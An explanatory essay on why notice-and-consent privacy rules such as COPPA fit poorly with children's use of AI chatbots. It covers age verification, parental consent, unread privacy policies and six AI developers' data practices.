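# Why notice and consent fails for AI systems used by children

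## What notice and consent is, and how the law applies it to children

Notice and consent is the rule that a company may use personal data if it has said what it will do and the person, or a parent, has agreed. Much of US privacy law rests on this rule, which American lawyers often call "notice and choice". For children under 13, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 (COPPA) requires a parent's consent. Congress passed it out of concern about websites that asked children for a name, an email address or a phone number. Children now also talk to AI systems, including general-purpose chatbots, companion apps that simulate a friend or a character, talking toys and school tutoring programs. They tell these systems things that web forms did not ask for, and companies can store the conversations, draw on them in later ones and train new models with them. Critics doubt that a parent's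 click on a consent form can govern all of this. Defenders of consent answer that families want different things, and that clearer notices and better consent forms would serve them better than one rule for everybody.

### What the company discloses and what agreement permits

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, described notice and consent in a report to Congress. In the chapter *Fair Information Practice Principles* (1998), the FTC called notice "the most fundamental principle", because people cannot make an informed choice about a practice they have not heard of. Before collecting data, a company should state who it is, what data it collects and how, what it will do with the data and who else will receive them. It should also state whether the person may refuse, what happens if they do, and how it keeps the data confidential and accurate.

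Consent comes second, and in the FTC's account it mainly concerns "secondary uses" of personal information, meaning uses beyond those needed to complete the transaction. A bookshop needs an address to deliver a book, but it does not need to add the buyer to a mailing list or sell that list, so the buyer should have a choice about those uses. The shop can offer the choice as an opt-in, where it needs the buyer's agreement first, or as an opt-out, where it can go ahead unless the buyer objects.

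Once a person has agreed, the company may do what the notice described, unless a more specific law forbids it. *The Illusion of Consent*, an article on the website of the Georgia State University law review, explains the appeal of this approach by comparing it to a contract: the company offers a service, the user provides data in exchange, the privacy policy sets the terms, and the user accepts them by clicking "I agree". But a company can satisfy the rule by accurately describing a bad practice. The law professor Fred Cate (2006) objected in *The Failure of Fair Information Practice Principles* that the FTC's approach lets a notice contain "virtually anything, irrespective of how unfair or unrelated its provisions may be".

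### From the 1970s principles to the privacy policy

The idea began as something broader. In the early 1970s the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) appointed a committee to study what computers were doing to record-keeping. Among the members was Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who had written ELIZA, one of the first chatbots. The committee did not object to people trading some privacy for a benefit, but it held that "both parties to the exchange should participate in setting the terms". In HEW's *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens* (1973) it proposed a federal code built on five principles:

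- No organisation may keep a system of personal records whose very existence is secret.
- People must be able to find out what a record holds about them and how the organisation uses it.
- People must be able to stop data obtained for one purpose from serving another without their consent.
- People must be able to correct or amend their records.
- Any organisation that handles such records must make sure the data are reliable for their intended use and take precautions against misuse.

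Only one of the five principles mentions consent, and it covers using data for a new purpose. The last principle binds the organisation whatever anyone agreed to. The committee also wanted criminal penalties and civil remedies to enforce the code. Congress drew on the principles for the Privacy Act of 1974, but that law covers federal agencies, not companies. In 1980 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, expanded the list to eight, with limits on how much data an organisation may collect and what it may do with that data afterwards.

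When commerce moved onto the web in the mid-1990s, little US privacy law applied to it. Courts had already ruled that selling customer lists did not violate the existing privacy torts. According to *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), by the privacy law scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog, companies hoped to avoid new statutes by regulating themselves. They offered to post privacy policies and give users some choice, usually an opt-out. The Clinton administration largely endorsed self-regulation in papers published in 1995 and 1997. Solove and Hartzog cite a count showing that 2% of websites had some form of privacy notice in 1998, and that nearly all of the most popular commercial sites had one by 2001.

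Privacy policies were voluntary promises, and customers who sued for breach of contract lost, mostly because they could not prove damages. One court remarked that the plaintiffs had not even claimed to have read the policy. The FTC enforced the policies instead, using its general power over unfair and deceptive trade practices and reasoning that a company that breaks its own privacy policy deceives its customers. This let the agency act against almost any business without a new law from Congress, but it also tied privacy protection to what each business chose to promise.

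Scholars disagree about how much protection was lost when the FTC settled on its five core principles in 1998 (notice, choice, access, security and enforcement). Cate points out that only security imposes a substantive standard. The older requirements that collection be fair and limited, and that data not be used for incompatible purposes, had disappeared or been reduced to notice. Solove and Hartzog think this reading was too bleak by 2014, because FTC settlements had by then established some baseline standards, such as those against unfair data security and retroactive changes to terms. Both accounts agree on where the FTC started in 1998, which is also when children's privacy law took shape.

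### COPPA's sequence for children under 13

None of the older codes dealt with children. The FTC adapted them in 1998 by having parents receive notice and give consent in the child's place, reasoning that children lack adults' judgment and analytical ability. The law already let minors get out of their contracts and required parental consent for their medical treatment. In a July 1997 letter, FTC staff had said that a site deceives people if it collects a child's details for one stated purpose and then uses them for another that parents would care about, without clearly disclosing it. They also said that selling or publishing a child's contact details without notifying the parents and getting their prior consent was likely to be unfair.

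Congress turned this into a statute, COPPA, the following year. COPPA applies to operators, the companies that run online services and are responsible for their data, if their service is directed to children under 13 or they have actual knowledge that they are collecting personal information from a child under 13. The FTC issued the detailed rule under the Act in 1999 and amended it in 2013 and again on 22 April 2025. Operators must comply with most of the latest amendments by 22 April 2026. The FTC (2025) restates the basic sequence in its notice of those amendments as follows.

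1. The operator gives notice twice, in a policy on its site and directly to the parent.
2. It obtains verifiable parental consent, meaning agreement by a method reasonably designed to ensure that the person agreeing is the child's parent. This has to happen before it collects, uses or discloses the child's personal information.
3. The parent may afterwards review what the operator has collected, have it deleted, and stop further use or collection.
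4. Throughout, the operator must keep the data secure, and must have procedures for how long it keeps them and how it deletes them.

The operator also may not require a child to give more personal information than is reasonably necessary to take part in a game or other activity.

COPPA therefore mixes two kinds of rule. Under a consent rule, a practice becomes lawful because somebody agreed to it, so legal disputes are about who agreed, what they knew and whether they could have refused. A duty-based safeguard binds the company whatever the user or parent agreed to. Steps 1 and 2 are consent rules, and step 3 lets the parent change her mind. The security requirement and the ban on asking for unnecessary data are duties, which the FTC has called "independent obligations". Stronger duties are possible. A general data minimisation rule would let a company collect and use only the data needed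 for a stated purpose. A duty of loyalty, of the kind a doctor owes a patient, would forbid a company to use people's data or trust against their interests. A duty not to train AI on children's conversations would apply even if a parent had consented to the training.

### How many children use AI chatbots

Common Sense Media (2026), an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,211 US children aged 9 to 17 about their free time, and included AI for the first time. Nearly half of the 9- to 12-year-olds had used a chatbot or companion, and 26% used AI at least weekly, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), by Common Sense Media's research director. The share who had used a chatbot or companion was 36% at age 9, 55% at 11 and 73% at 13. With only about 135 children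 per year of age, each of these figures could be off by about eight percentage points, but the increase with age is much larger than that. The most popular chatbots officially require users to be at least 13.

The pattern is similar in Britain. Ofcom, the communications regulator, found that about eight in ten children had used a chatbot in the previous six months, compared with two thirds of adults (*Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots*, 2026). The survey covered 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents. Sources disagree about which children the exact figure, 81%, describes. Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026) applies it to internet users aged 8 to 17, while Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* applies it to 11- to 17-year-olds. Of the children who used chatbots, 35% did so every day.

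What children discuss with chatbots matters more for their privacy than how often they log in, but the evidence on it is less firm. In the Ofcom survey, 53% of child users reported using chatbots for schoolwork or homework and 9% for company or someone to talk to. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reported that about one in ten US teenagers had received emotional support from a chatbot. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (Chatterjee, 2026), NPR's report on the Common Sense Media survey, put personal use much higher, with most children turning to chatbots for homework and when they felt stressed, lonely or anxious. Differences in the survey questions probably explain much of the gap, since a child who asks for advice about a quarrel may well not count it as "company".

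A parent has to know about a service before any consent to it can mean much, and parents often do not know whether their teenagers use chatbots. *What parents say about their teen's AI use* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17 and their parents, conducted in autumn 2025. It found that 64% of the teenagers used chatbots, while 51% of the parents thought theirs did and about three in ten were unsure. Only 18% of the parents were comfortable with their teenager getting emotional support or advice from a chatbot. These teenagers are too old for COPPA, so the survey is not direct evidence about under-13s.

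### The path of one message

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, an 11-year-old girl in the United States uses a popular general-purpose chatbot for her fractions homework. When she finishes, she types that her mother is ill and has to go back into hospital on Monday, and that she has not told anyone at school.

Her message goes to the company's servers with her account identifier, the time and some details about her device. If she had spoken, software would first have turned the speech into text. The model generates a reply based on the message and the earlier part of the conversation. The company then stores the message and the reply in a log, partly so that she can find the conversation again.

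Once the message is logged, the company can use it in several ways at once. If the chatbot has persistent memory, software extracts a short fact, such as "mother is in hospital", and supplies it to the model in later conversations. Automated filters may scan the exchange for signs of danger or abuse, and human reviewers, who may be contractors, read a small share of conversations. The company may also choose the conversation for training. In that case it will usually remove the account details and add the text to a very large training set, which is then used to adjust the model's numerical parameters. The finished model contains no entry for the girl that an engineer could look up and delete, although models sometimes memorise passages closely enough to reproduce them. Companies differ in the details, and some skip a stage or keep children's accounts out of it.

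Under the FTC's 1998 definition, replying to the child is the transaction, and training on her messages is plainly a secondary use. Memory is harder to classify because it may improve her next conversation. The table shows where a typical US consumer service asks for anyone's agreement.

| Stage | Account that gives an age of 13 or over | Account the company knows belongs to a child under 13 |
|---|---|---|
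| Input | The user accepts the terms and privacy policy once, at sign-up | The parent gets direct notice and consents before collection |
| Stored log | No new request; the user can usually delete conversations | No new request; the parent can review and delete |
| Extracted memory | A setting, often on by default | No separate request if the parent's notice covered it |
| Review | No request | No separate request |
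| Training set | Often a setting that lets the user refuse | The first consent, plus a separate one for most disclosures to other companies |
| Trained model | No request | No request |

The girl's conversation falls in the middle column because she gave a false year of birth to get past the sign-up page. She clicked once, months before her mother fell ill. Her mother has received no notice, either as the parent or as the patient whose illness is now in the log. Under COPPA, the operator of a general-audience chatbot does not have to notify the mother until it has actual knowledge that the user is under 13.

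## How services find out who is a child

How much an operator must do to find out who is a child depends on its audience. A child-directed service, such as a talking toy or an alphabet app, must treat every user as under 13 and get a parent's consent for each one. The FTC decides whether a service is child-directed by looking at its subject matter, characters, music, language and advertising, along with any evidence of who uses it. If a service meets this test but children are not its main audience, the FTC calls it a mixed-audience service. A building game that attracts both 10-year-olds and university students might be one. The operator of a mixed-audience service may screen visitors by age and give COPPA's protections only to those it identifies as under 13. The FTC's 2025 amendments require the screen to be neutral, so the form cannot start at a preset age or encourage visitors to enter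 a false one.

All other services are general-audience services, to which the actual-knowledge test applies. Most popular chatbots are presented as general-audience services. A chatbot does not become child-directed merely because its answers are suitable for children. But if part of it is directed to children, such as a tutor for primary pupils, the operator must treat everyone who uses that part as a child. If children are not that part's main audience, the operator may screen its users by age instead.

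### Actual knowledge and the reasons to avoid it

An operator has actual knowledge when it knows a user's age, for instance because she entered a birth date that makes her 11 or because her father wrote in to complain. Under the FTC's COPPA enforcement policy statement of February 2026, a general-audience operator also has actual knowledge if its age-verification tool identifies a user as 11. Being able to work out a user's age does not give an operator actual knowledge, and FTC guidance does not require general-audience services to investigate.

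This test is hard to apply to chatbots because children tell them so much. A girl who asks for help with her fifth-grade fractions has effectively revealed her age, but no employee may ever read the sentence. COPPA's text does not settle whether a company knows something that only its software has processed.

Operators also have a reason not to find out who is a child. An operator that learns a user is 11 must notify a parent and get consent, or stop collecting her data. For a chatbot, stopping usually means closing the account, because it cannot answer a message without collecting it. An operator that asks for a birth date once and accepts whatever the user enters has no such duty. Fairplay, a US group that campaigns against marketing to children, accuses platforms of "purposefully overlooking the presence of underage users" in *Welcoming Senate Passage of COPPA 2.0*, and the US government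 alleged in 2024 that TikTok knowingly let children under 13 open ordinary accounts.

### Birth dates, documents and faces

Every way of checking age makes two kinds of mistakes. It can mistake a child for an adult, or a 12-year-old for a 14-year-old, so that the child gets a service meant for older people and her parent gets no notice. It can also mistake an adult for a child. The adult then loses features, sends a selfie or an identity document to get them back, or gives up on the service. Under COPPA, a general-audience company loses customers when it makes the second mistake but faces little penalty for the first, as long as it did not know the user was a child.

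The cheapest method is to ask for a birth date. The best-known evidence against it comes from *Why Parents Help Their Children Lie to Facebook About Age*, for which danah boyd, Eszter Hargittai, Jason Schultz and colleagues surveyed 1,007 US parents of children aged 10 to 14 in 2011, when Facebook's minimum age was 13. Among parents of 12-year-olds, 55% reported that their child had an account. Most of these parents had known about it when the child signed up, and 76% had helped to create it. The researchers partly blamed COPPA. Companies avoided the cost of parental consent by banning under-13s, so parents who wanted to allow an account had to help the child lie. The survey relied on parents' memories and covered one social network, but most chatbot companies have set the same minimum age for much the same reason.

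A false birth date also does damage for years. An 8-year-old who claims to be 13 becomes an adult in the company's records at 13. Ofcom reported in *A third of children have false social media age of 18+* (2022) that about a third of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an account age of at least 18.

The evidence for chatbots is less direct. The Common Sense Media survey found that chatbot use is common well below the usual minimum age of 13. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* notes that children mentioned ChatGPT most, with 40% of all 9- to 17-year-olds naming it. Not all of the users under 13 lied about their age, since some use a parent's account and some chatbots don't require users to sign in.

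A company can instead check a government document, or accept a payment card as a sign that the holder is an adult. Software can reliably read a date of birth from a passport, but a child can borrow a parent's card, or a parent's document if nobody compares the photograph with the child's face. Adults without documents fail the document check, and the company also accumulates sensitive images. *California Takes Action on Youth Online Safety*, by the US law firm Kelley Drye, cites the 2025 breach at the chat platform Discord, which exposed identity-document photographs of about 70,000 users.

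Face estimation needs no document. The user takes a selfie, and a model estimates their age from it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested six algorithms in its *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024). On a set of visa photographs, the average error was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in 2014, and errors were almost always larger for female faces. Errors for teenagers tend to be smaller. Yoti, a British company that sells the technology, has reported average errors of 1 to 1.5 years for them.

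An average error of 1.3 years in estimating age is large when the threshold is 13. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 1.6 years. A child of ten and a half would then pass for 13 or older about 6% of the time, and a child of twelve and a half about 38% of the time. The service would also turn away about 38% of children aged thirteen and a half, few of whom have a document they could use to appeal. Shops and websites that sell to adults allow for such errors by asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age. With a similar margin above 13, a service would have to ask for proof from most of the teenagers it is allowed to admit.

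### Predicting age from behaviour

Unlike a shop, a chatbot company can use an account's behaviour as evidence of the user's age. In *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction for ChatGPT Users*, Panzer (2026) reports for Bloomberg that OpenAI began rolling out age prediction for ChatGPT on 20 January 2026, and that the company had faced seven lawsuits over psychological harm in 2025. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers the general topics of conversation, the times of day when someone is active, the age of the account and the user's stated age. It can override the birth date the user gave at sign-up.

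Since August 2026, ChatGPT's age prediction system has also helped determine who gets ChatGPT for Teens, a version whose rules forbid romantic language and any suggestion that the model has feelings. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that users are placed in this version automatically if they give an age of 13 to 17 or the system predicts they are under 18. An adult placed there by mistake can leave by providing a selfie or an identity document, which an outside company, Persona, checks. TechRound reported that Persona deletes the images within seven days and gives OpenAI only a date of birth or a confirmation that the person is 18 or older. If the system instead mistakes a teenager for an adult and the teenager's protections are about to end, a linked parent cannot correct the error. Only the teenager can complete the check, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT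 user turns 18*.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested whether ChatGPT would move children who had registered as adults to its teen version. Over many days of repeated testing, none of the adult-registered accounts switched, even after testers typed that they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. The result can't be read as an error rate, because the accounts were new and belonged to professional testers, whose habits may not resemble a real 13-year-old's. But a plain statement of age is about the strongest evidence a conversation can contain, and the accounts still did not switch. The Institute gets some of its money from the makers of products it reviews, though it keeps editorial control of the results.

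The system also separates users at 18, whereas COPPA covers children under 13. If it identifies an 11-year-old as a minor, it gives her a version designed for 13- to 17-year-olds without establishing that she is under 13. She may well be safer with that version, but her mother still gets no notice.

Other companies have set different age rules. Google lets parents create and supervise accounts for children under 13, and in 2025 it began offering its Gemini chatbot on those accounts, though parents can switch it off. That year it also began using other US users' searches and YouTube viewing to estimate whether they were under 18. Character.AI, an app on which people talk to invented characters, announced in October 2025 that it would end open-ended conversations for under-18s, whom it would identify using its own age model and outside checkers. Anthropic requires users of its Claude chatbot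 to be at least 18. In December 2025 it described software that flags users who say in conversation that they are minors. The company closes their accounts once it confirms that they are.

### Age signals from the device

California's Digital Age Assurance Act moves the question of a user's age from the app to the phone. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it applies from 1 January 2027. The state amended it in September 2026, and GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), a page on a bill-tracking site, reproduces the final text.

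1. When someone sets up a device, the operating system asks the account holder, who must be an adult or the user's parent, for the age or birth date of the device's primary user.
2. The operating system converts the answer into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. When a user downloads and launches an app, its developer must request the bracket from the operating system or the app store.
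4. The developer then has actual knowledge of the user's age range in law, even if it deliberately ignores the signal.

Providers must add the question to older devices by 1 July 2027. A developer with "clear and convincing" internal information that the signal is wrong must use that information instead. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and penalties are up to $2,500 per affected child for a negligent violation and up to $7,500 for an intentional one.

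The fourth step removes much of the incentive not to know a user's age, because the developer has to ask and cannot disclaim the answer. It may also matter for federal law, since an operator told that a user is "under 13" will find it hard to claim that it did not know. The Act provides age information that other laws use, including Adam's Law, which sets rules for chatbots, but does not itself require anyone to obtain a parent's consent.

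Nobody checks the age the account holder enters, however, so the signal is still self-declared. An adult now enters it once for the whole device, which makes it harder for a child to lie to each app. But the 2011 survey suggests that parents may enter false ages too, and a parent who does so to unlock one app now gives the wrong age to all of them. The signal describes the device's primary user, so an 11-year-old using her mother's tablet appears as an adult, and the Act creates no liability for what happens on a shared device. The developer's duty to request the signal also begins with a download, so a child who only uses a chatbot in a browser may not trigger it.

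### Data collected only to check age

Until 2026, COPPA obstructed some of these methods. A photograph of a child is personal information, and an operator needs a parent's consent before collecting it, but an operator that takes a selfie to estimate age does not yet know whether the user is a child. FTC leaders acknowledged this "chicken-versus-egg" dilemma at a workshop in January 2026, according to Cooley's *FTC Issues COPPA Enforcement Discretion Policy* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The FTC had declined to make an exception for such photographs in its 2025 amendments. It had also declined to require services to verify self-declared ages, because it lacked evidence about the costs and benefits.

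The FTC's policy statement of February 2026 reversed the position on photographs in practice, without changing the rule. The FTC will not act against a general-audience or mixed-audience operator that collects personal information without parental consent to determine a user's age. The operator must use the data for nothing else, delete them promptly, secure them and disclose the practice in its privacy policy. Any outside checker must assure the operator in writing that it will do the same, and the operator must take reasonable steps to establish that the method is likely to be accurate. The policy does not cover services aimed primarily at children, because they must already treat every user as a child.

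The FTC also promised to review the rule, and its statement stays in force until the agency amends the rule or withdraws the statement. The statement binds only the FTC, and McDermott's *FTC issues COPPA Policy Statement* notes that it does not restrict state attorneys general, who can also enforce COPPA. California's signal mostly avoids the problem because, according to the FTC's 2025 notice, age information from a source other than the child, such as a reliable third-party platform, is not personal information collected from a child.

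The statement removes a legal risk of checking users' ages, but a company still takes on new duties when it learns which users are children. If a chatbot company installs an accurate tool and discovers a million 11-year-olds, it has to notify their parents.

### Teenagers and the bills to include them

COPPA protects children only until they turn 13, a line Congress chose in 1998. An earlier version of the bill would have required operators to make reasonable efforts to notify the parents of 13- to 16-year-olds and let them limit the use of their children's data. Congress dropped that requirement, partly because it thought younger children in particular lacked the judgment to decide what to disclose. Civil liberties groups had also warned that teenagers might stop looking for sensitive information if their parents were notified. COPPA therefore treats a 13-year-old as an adult, who can accept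 a chatbot's terms alone.

Some states have filled part of the gap. California requires a business to get consent from 13- to 15-year-olds themselves before selling or sharing their data, but only if the business has actual knowledge of their age. A bill analysis for the California Legislature noted that an age signal could give businesses that knowledge.

The Senate and the House have each passed their own version of a federal extension known as COPPA 2.0. The Senate passed its version by unanimous consent on 5 March 2026. It extends the restrictions to ages 13 to 16 unless the teenagers themselves agree, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The House included its version in the KIDS Act, a package of online safety bills that it passed by 267 votes to 117 on 29 June. The House text defines "child" as under 14 and "teen" as 14 to 17, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *June 2026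 Redline Comparison* (2026).

The House text also replaces the actual knowledge test with a broader one, which holds an operator responsible if it knew or "should have known" that a user was a minor. The Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026) expects courts to read this as covering what a reasonably diligent person would have learned. For chatbots this could matter more than the change in age limits, because a company with thousands of messages about fifth-grade homework in its logs would have trouble arguing that a diligent person would not have learned that children were using its service.

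Neither version was law by October 2026. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) reported that the chambers were still split, mainly over whether platforms should owe minors a duty of care, and that the House had left a proposal for app-store age signals out of its package.

### The objection that age checks affect everyone

A service has to check adults as well as children to find out who is a child. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital civil liberties group, argued that the House's broader test would make this routine even though it does not mention age verification. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) reports his view that most services will no longer be able to trust their users and will collect more information before any lawsuit arises, including driving licences, passports, face scans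 and records of activity. People who want to ask a chatbot about an illness or their sexuality may then decide not to ask. Minors also have free-speech rights, and EFF called California's original Act a "censorship trap", arguing that a service that knows a user is a minor has a reason to block lawful material.

The US Supreme Court has upheld a Texas law that requires pornography sites to verify users' ages, applying a moderately demanding constitutional test. The Congressional Research Service notes that some courts have applied the strictest test to limits on minors' access to other online platforms and struck them down.

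A rule for children cannot work if nobody knows who the children are, whether it relies on consent or imposes a duty on companies. A ban on training models with the conversations of under-13s, for example, protects a girl only if the company can tell that she is under 13. The analysis prepared for the California Assembly before it voted on the Act, which LexBlog quotes, found that enforcement of the state's existing child-protection laws remained "stymied by a basic infrastructure gap". The choice is then how much data the age signal should carry. An age bracket from the phone gives a chatbot far less data than a passport scan does. EFF (2026) formally withdrew its opposition to the amending bill after changes in July 2026.

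The privacy objection to age checks is strongest where a misjudged adult loses a lot. If a company bars everyone it takes for a minor, it needs an accurate method and an appeal, which usually means a face scan or a document. If it only stops training on those users' conversations, a misjudged adult loses nothing and has no reason to appeal, so the company can use a rough signal and treat users as children when in doubt. It can also apply the protection to everybody and collect no age data at all. California's Age-Appropriate Design Code of 2022 included this option for businesses that did not want to estimate age.

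## Whether anyone reads and understands the notice

The notice COPPA requires helps a parent decide only if it contains the facts that matter and the parent reads and understands it.

### How long reading would take

In about 2007 Aleecia McDonald, a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, asked the privacy researcher Lorrie Cranor what would happen if everybody read the privacy policy of every website they visited. Cranor told her not to be ridiculous, according to Tkacik (2017), in *Cranor stresses the need to test privacy policies*, but the two went on to work out how long it would take. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies* (2008), used a simple formula:

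hours per year = sites visited × words per policy ÷ words read per minute ÷ 60

A typical privacy policy on the 75 most popular websites had 2,514 words, which takes about 10 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, a normal speed for someone with a high-school education. McDonald and Cranor estimated that the average American visited 1,462 different sites a year. Reading each site's policy once would therefore take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day. Their lower and upper estimates were 181 and 304 hours. Their paper's conclusion gives 201 hours instead of 244, but this looks like a slip, because the value it gives for the time, $3,534 a year, matches 244 hours at the paper's own hourly rates.

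The weakest input to McDonald and Cranor's estimate is the number of sites a person visits each year. They found no good yearly count, so they scaled up monthly figures from the ratings company Nielsen by assuming how often people return to the same sites. They also assumed that people read policies word for word. Volunteers needed about six minutes to find one simple fact in a policy, and skimming at that rate would reduce the total to 154 hours a year.

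The same calculation gives a much smaller total for a family's AI services. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) covers 74 versions of AI developers' privacy policies, dating up to August 2025. Their average length was 3,346 words, about 54% more than the average for ordinary software in 2019. Suppose the family of the 11-year-old with the fractions homework uses five services: a chatbot, a companion app, a school tutoring program, a talking toy and a voice assistant. If each has a policy of average length, one parent needs 67 minutes to read all five at 250 words a minute, or 96 minutes at 175. OpenAI's policy went through 22 versions between February 2021 and June 2025, about five a year. A parent who reread all five policies that often would spend between five and six hours a year on them at the faster speed.

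A determined parent could manage that, so reading time is a weaker objection for AI services alone than for the whole web. Understanding the text is harder. Tao and colleagues applied the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates a US school grade from the length of sentences and words. The median for 2025 was 15.7, the level of a student late in a college degree. The formula doesn't measure whether anyone understood the text, but the wording also suggests that it is hard to understand. Three-quarters of the sentences contained at least one vague word, such as "might" or "sometimes".

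### The fictitious social network

People don't spend ten minutes reading a policy. For *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2016), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch recruited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. The students all studied communication, and the researchers told them that their university had been asked to evaluate the site, as UConn Today's *The Privacy Paradox* (2016) reported. To join, they had to accept a privacy policy and terms of service modelled on those of real networks, each between 4,000 and 8,000 words. The researchers had added a clause that let NameDrop share data with the National Security Agency and employers, and another that required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Users without children remained bound by it until 2050.

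Most students (74%) used a quick-join button that skipped the privacy policy. Those who opened it spent 73 seconds on average on a text that takes about half an hour to read. Everyone had to pass through the terms of service, which take about 16 minutes to read, and students spent 51 seconds on them on average. The median was 14 seconds for each document, enough to read about 60 words. The privacy policy was accepted by 97% of students and the terms by 93%. Only nine students mentioned the first-born clause.

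The 98% figure is the share of students who missed the inserted clauses, not the share who agreed to give up a child, as UConn Today reported. Some of those who missed the clauses declined the terms anyway. The setting may also have made the students careless, since they had reason to trust their own university, and a few may have noticed the clause and taken it for a joke. The reading times, however, do not depend on what students chose to mention, and field data are no more encouraging. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch cite a study that tracked more than 48,000 visitors to software companies' websites and found that fewer than 0.2% opened the terms.

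Older people report more concern about online privacy than younger ones, and more of them claim to read policies. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) therefore repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over in *Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”*. This time 78% skipped the privacy policy and 91% accepted it, although it let NameDrop switch on a user's camera or microphone at any time. Another 83% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney or another "redundant organ". Neither experiment asked parents to decide for a child, and they may take more care when doing so than when deciding for themselves.

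In a submission to Canada's privacy commissioner, Obar (2016) argued that shorter and clearer policies would not be enough, because people treat any notice as an obstacle to what they came to do. Many people also misunderstand what a privacy policy is. In *Persistent Misperceptions*, Turow, Hennessy and Draper (2018) traced this misunderstanding among Americans from 2003 to 2015 and identified groups with misplaced confidence in the label "privacy policy". The label may reassure these people even if they never open the policy.

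### What children understand about their data

Children who accept a chatbot's terms themselves would also have to understand the notice. Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri (2020), in *Digital by Default*, ran 28 focus groups with 169 children aged 11 to 16 at six British secondary schools. They distinguished data people give, traces they leave by using a service, and data a company infers from both. The 11-year-old gives data when she types that her mother is ill, and she leaves traces such as the hour she writes and the device she uses. If the company concludes that she is anxious, or under 13, it has inferred data about her.

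The children understood the data they gave deliberately far better than the data companies recorded or inferred about them. They removed photographs, switched accounts, invented names and thought carefully about which friends would see a post. Many also knew that searching leaves a trace, but most were surprised that companies record details such as time spent on a page, or that anyone would pay for them. They found inference the hardest to understand, and although most had noticed advertisements that matched their searches, few considered how the same methods shape the rest of what they see online.

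The researchers attribute this to children first learning about privacy from family and friends, then applying the same expectations to companies. Some talked about "the people" at Instagram and assumed they would behave decently. Others believed that a false name or a private browsing window, which would fool a parent, would also fool the company. One 11- or 12-year-old boy trusted his school's handling of his data because "they're my school". Several could not see why anyone would want information about somebody as ordinary as them.

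Children also doubted that they had a choice. Some asked why a company calls it consent if you have to agree before you can use the service. *Children's data lives, in their own words*, by the British research agency Revealing Reality, likewise reports that children often can't join the services their friends use without handing over data.

For younger children the evidence is thinner. In an earlier report on the same project, Stoilova, Livingstone and Nandagiri (2019), in *Children’s data and privacy online*, reviewed 105 studies and sorted the findings by age:

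| Age | Privacy among people they know | Privacy from companies and institutions |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | Are beginning to understand secrets; welcome tracking by a trusted adult | Broadly trusting; little research |
| 8 to 11 | Follow rules about sharing; think of danger as strangers | Struggle to recognise advertising or judge who is trustworthy; little research |
| 12 to 17 | Manage how others see them; weigh risks but favour immediate benefits | Know about advertising and location tracking; see data as scattered and static |

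The gap in the research covers most of the ages that COPPA protects. Children also don't all reach understanding at the same age, as the researchers met well-informed 11-year-olds and confused 16-year-olds. Their focus groups were small, and schools picked the participants from volunteers, so the findings show how children reason but not how many reason that way.

These studies predate ChatGPT, and a chatbot probably makes the misunderstanding worse, because talking to one feels like the kind of privacy children know best. The review *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK): Human-Centered AI Safety for Youth* (2026) reports that children are often unsure whether a voice assistant is recording them, and that chatbots that behave like trusted partners can encourage them to disclose more. The same system may also let a parent monitor the child, record others in the household and collect data for the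 company. *Children's Mental Models of AI Reasoning* (2025) cites research in which older children did not always have a deeper grasp of how AI works, though that work concerns how children think an AI system reasons, not whether they know what its operator keeps.

### What six AI developers disclosed

A careful reader of a chatbot's notice would still miss a good deal. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the consumer chatbots of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates had nearly 90% of the US market. The team started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025, followed its links, and opened new accounts to collect whatever documents the sign-up pages, chat windows and settings led to. They found 28 documents, six of them from OpenAI. They coded these by hand, using categories drawn mainly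 from California's privacy law, and a second team member checked each person's coding.

One paper concluded that all six companies it examined appeared to train on users' conversations by default, though they usually excluded business customers unless those customers opted in.

| Company | Refusing training | How long it kept chats | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | No route stated | Some indefinitely | No separate training rule stated |
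| Anthropic | A setting | 30 days if the user refused training, otherwise five years | Not admitted |
| Google | No clear route, according to the paper's text | 18 months by default; three years for chats that human reviewers had seen | Trained on chats of 13- to 17-year-olds only if they opted in |
| Meta | No clear route | No fixed limit | Admitted from 13; no separate training rule stated |
| Microsoft | A setting | Deleted periodically | Did not train on signed-in users under 18 |
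| OpenAI | A setting | Some indefinitely | Admitted from 13; no separate training rule stated |

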